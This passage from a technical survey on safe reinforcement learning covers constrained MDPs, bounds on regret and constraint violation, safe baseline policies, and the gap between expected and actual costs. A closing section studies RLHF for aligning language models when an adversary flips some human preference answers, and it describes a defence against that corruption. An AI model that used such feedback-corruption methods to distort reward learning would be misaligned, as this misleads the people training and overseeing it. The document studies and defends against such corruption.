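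This argument assumes that expected losses are the same in every episode. If they change, the best safe policy for the whole run may do poorly in a particular episode, and the learner can beat it in that episode while breaking the safety limit. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) describes a similar obstacle. The usual proof for primal-dual methods would have to compare the learner with a different best safe policy in each episode, but regret compares it with one policy for the whole run.

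### The value of a safe starting policy

All these learners may break the limit while they learn. Avoiding this takes outside knowledge, usually a policy the designer already knows is safe. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume a known policy whose expected cost is below the limit by a margin d. Their learner follows this policy until its estimates are precise enough. It then picks the policy with the lowest optimistic estimate of loss among those that would be safe even under a pessimistic estimate of their cost.

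With high probability, this learner never breaks the limit on expected cost. When T is large, its total regret is of order L³√(S³|A|T)/d, which is L/d times the bound for the linear-programming method of Efroni and colleagues. That factor is 100 for L = 10 steps and a margin of d = 0.1.

Liu and colleagues can keep total violation below a constant, however long the run, if the designer knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and what its cost is. This total lets episodes below the limit offset episodes above it. Their algorithm targets a cost below the limit by a margin that shrinks roughly like 1/√t after t episodes, and the resulting slack in later episodes makes up for early violations.

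*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) considers losses that change arbitrarily but costs drawn from a fixed distribution. Its learner mixes the policy being tried with the known safe one. Suppose the van's designer knows only that the slow road has an expected cost of at most 0.4, so that d = 0.1, and that the fast road may have a cost of 1. Before each trip, the learner picks the slow road with probability (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.4) = 5/6. The expected cost is then at most 5/6 × 0.4 + 1/6 × 1 = 0.5. If the designer knew that the slow road's cost was zero, the van could try the fast road on half of its trips instead of a sixth.

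A small margin therefore slows learning, even if much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, have the learner first look for a policy with more slack, without breaking the limit during the search. It finds one with a margin of at least ρ/2 within a number of episodes of order 1/(dρ), and uses that policy as its new safe option. Total regret is of order

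√T/ρ + 1/(dρ),

leaving out logarithms and the size of the MDP. They also prove that no learner that stays within the limits can improve on this dependence on T, d and ρ.

With a million episodes, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, this expression is 2,200. The original 2024 bound, of order √T/d² for small d, gives 10 million. Zuo and Stradi also improve the bound for the 2024 algorithm to √T/d, which gives 100,000. The learner sees only the losses and costs along its own path and doesn't know the transitions.

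When no safe policy is known, another algorithm from the 2024 work keeps total violation at order 1/ρ⁴, however long the run. This guarantee is stronger than the constant bound of Liu and colleagues because safe episodes can't offset violations in other episodes. But the bound grows quickly as the slack ρ shrinks, with 1/ρ⁴ rising from 16 at ρ = 0.5 to 10,000 at ρ = 0.1.

### Expected costs and actual trips

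Even a guarantee for every episode covers only the expected cost. A van whose route is chosen by a coin flip before each trip has zero violation, while the van that alternates has a violation of 0.25 per trip. Both vans pass the school on half of their trips, so people there would hardly notice a difference.

Ruling out cancellation between episodes matters more when each episode's expected cost is important in itself. Suppose a hundred vans follow the day's policy. If a separate coin flip chooses each van's route, about 50 pass the school every day, but if the policy alternates between routes, all 100 pass it one day and none the next. Cancellation also matters when the cost is the probability of an accident, because a day with twice the permitted risk is more dangerous whatever happens on other days.

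A designer who cares about single trips can limit the probability that a trip's actual cost exceeds a chosen amount. The learner then records the cost so far as part of the state and adds a cost of 1 at the end of the trip if the total exceeds that amount. The result is again a constrained MDP, but with more states. In the van example, a probability limit of 0.01 would force the learner to take the slow road at least 99% of the time.

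### What low regret allows

Suppose an accident has a loss of 1 and all other losses are negligible. A bound of 1,000 on total regret over a million trips would allow the learner to have an accident on each of its first thousand trips and then drive perfectly. A regret bound limits how much more total harm the learner causes than the comparator, but does little to constrain when the harm occurs or how much of it occurs at once.

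The comparator may also be dangerous, in which case low regret does not make the learner safe. If even the safest available road averages one accident per hundred trips, a learner with zero regret still has about 10,000 accidents in a million trips. On a network with an accident-free road, a learner with an average regret of 0.001 accidents per trip has about 1,000, a tenth as many despite its higher regret.

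Constraints don't remove this problem, because the comparator is only as safe as the limit requires. García and Fernández list the choice of limit as a main drawback of constrained criteria, along with the fact that these criteria don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term. A loose limit is easy to satisfy, but a strict one may rule out every useful policy.

The episodic model also assumes that the environment resets after every episode, however badly the last one ended. A real helicopter can't recover from a crash on its own. Some methods in the survey therefore let the learner explore only with policies that maintain a chosen probability of returning to the starting state. The regret bounds for episodic problems don't need this condition, because the reset guarantees that return.

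### Safe training and safe results

Regret and violation during learning matter most when the program learns in the real world. If it trains in a simulator, crashes do no harm, and the designer mainly needs the final policy to be safe.

Low violation with cancellation guarantees only that a policy drawn at random from all those used during training is safe on average. The last policy may still be unsafe, because training can oscillate between safe and unsafe policies and end on an unsafe one. Müller and colleagues prove that, with a known model, their method brings the last policy's loss within ε of the best safe loss and exceeds each limit by at most ε, but the number of updates grows like 1/ε¹⁰.

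*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the last policy when the learner approximates some quantities instead of computing them exactly. Its bound guarantees that this policy is within order ε of the best safe policy only if the approximation error is of order ε⁴. Ignoring constants, getting within 0.1 would require an approximation error of about 0.0001, which neural networks are not generally guaranteed to achieve.

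*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation* tests a price-based method with deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The program decides which warehouse containers, called totes, to send to human or robotic stations so that workers can combine their contents. The goal is to maximise the number of totes emptied per hour, subject to limits on the share of larger totes and on the balance between totes being emptied and totes being filled.

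In realistic simulations, the method found a single policy that met all the constraints, although the theory guarantees this only for a mixture of policies. These operational measures are the criteria for evaluating the trained policies in the experiment. The convergence guarantee uses the regret of the player that sets the weights on the constraints. This regret indicates how close the mixture is to a solution of the game, rather than how much the learner lost during training.

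The paper also proves that, if the problem is reformulated, one can pick a single policy from the mixture with nearly the same Lagrangian value as the game's solution. Under the ordinary Lagrangian, a policy can have that value and still be unsafe. With a Lagrange multiplier of 0.6, for example, always taking the fast road has a Lagrangian value of 0.5, the same as the value of the game, but exceeds the limit on every trip.

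### Risk-averse learning from human feedback

Designers who can't write down a loss function can use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare examples of the program's behaviour and the learner infers a reward function from their answers. Developers use this method to align language models with human preferences. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study the case where the goal is a good static CVaR and some of the answers are false.

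After each episode, a person compares the learner's run with one fixed reference run. The person is more likely to prefer the learner's run the higher its total reward is relative to the reference run's. An adversary sees each answer and may reverse it, up to C times in T episodes. Regret is defined as usual for static CVaR and calculated from the true rewards.

A false answer can distort the estimated rewards most when it concerns an unusual run, because the learner has little other evidence about such runs. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its estimates are uncertain, and it fixes each weight before receiving the answer. It then plans for CVaR using the most favourable rewards that fit the weighted data.

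Suppose the transitions are known and the reward is a weighted sum of n known features. The main terms of total regret are then

(n/κ)√(T/τ) + nC/(κτ),

up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is the smallest rate at which the probability of a preference changes with the difference in rewards. It is small if people's answers are almost certain for large differences, since such answers reveal little about the exact size of the difference.

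The term for honest feedback grows like 1/√τ, as in the best bounds for static CVaR with numerical losses. The term for false answers grows like 1/τ, because CVaR can multiply the weight of a bad run by up to 1/τ and the adversary can concentrate on those runs. With 10,000 episodes, the two terms are equal at about 22 false answers when τ = 0.05, compared with 100 when τ = 1, which is the ordinary expected total. The guarantee is therefore more sensitive to manipulated feedback when the designer gives more weight to rare bad outcomes.

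If the transitions are also unknown, regret has an additional term of order (L/τ)(S|A| + S√(|A|T)). In experiments with four kinds of attack, the weighted method consistently had lower total regret than the unweighted version. The learner needs an upper bound on the number of false answers in advance.

The comparator in this work is the best policy for the rewards reflected in people's honest comparisons of two runs. If people consistently overlook a kind of harm in these comparisons, it affects neither the learner's score nor the comparator's, so regret can be zero while the harm continues.
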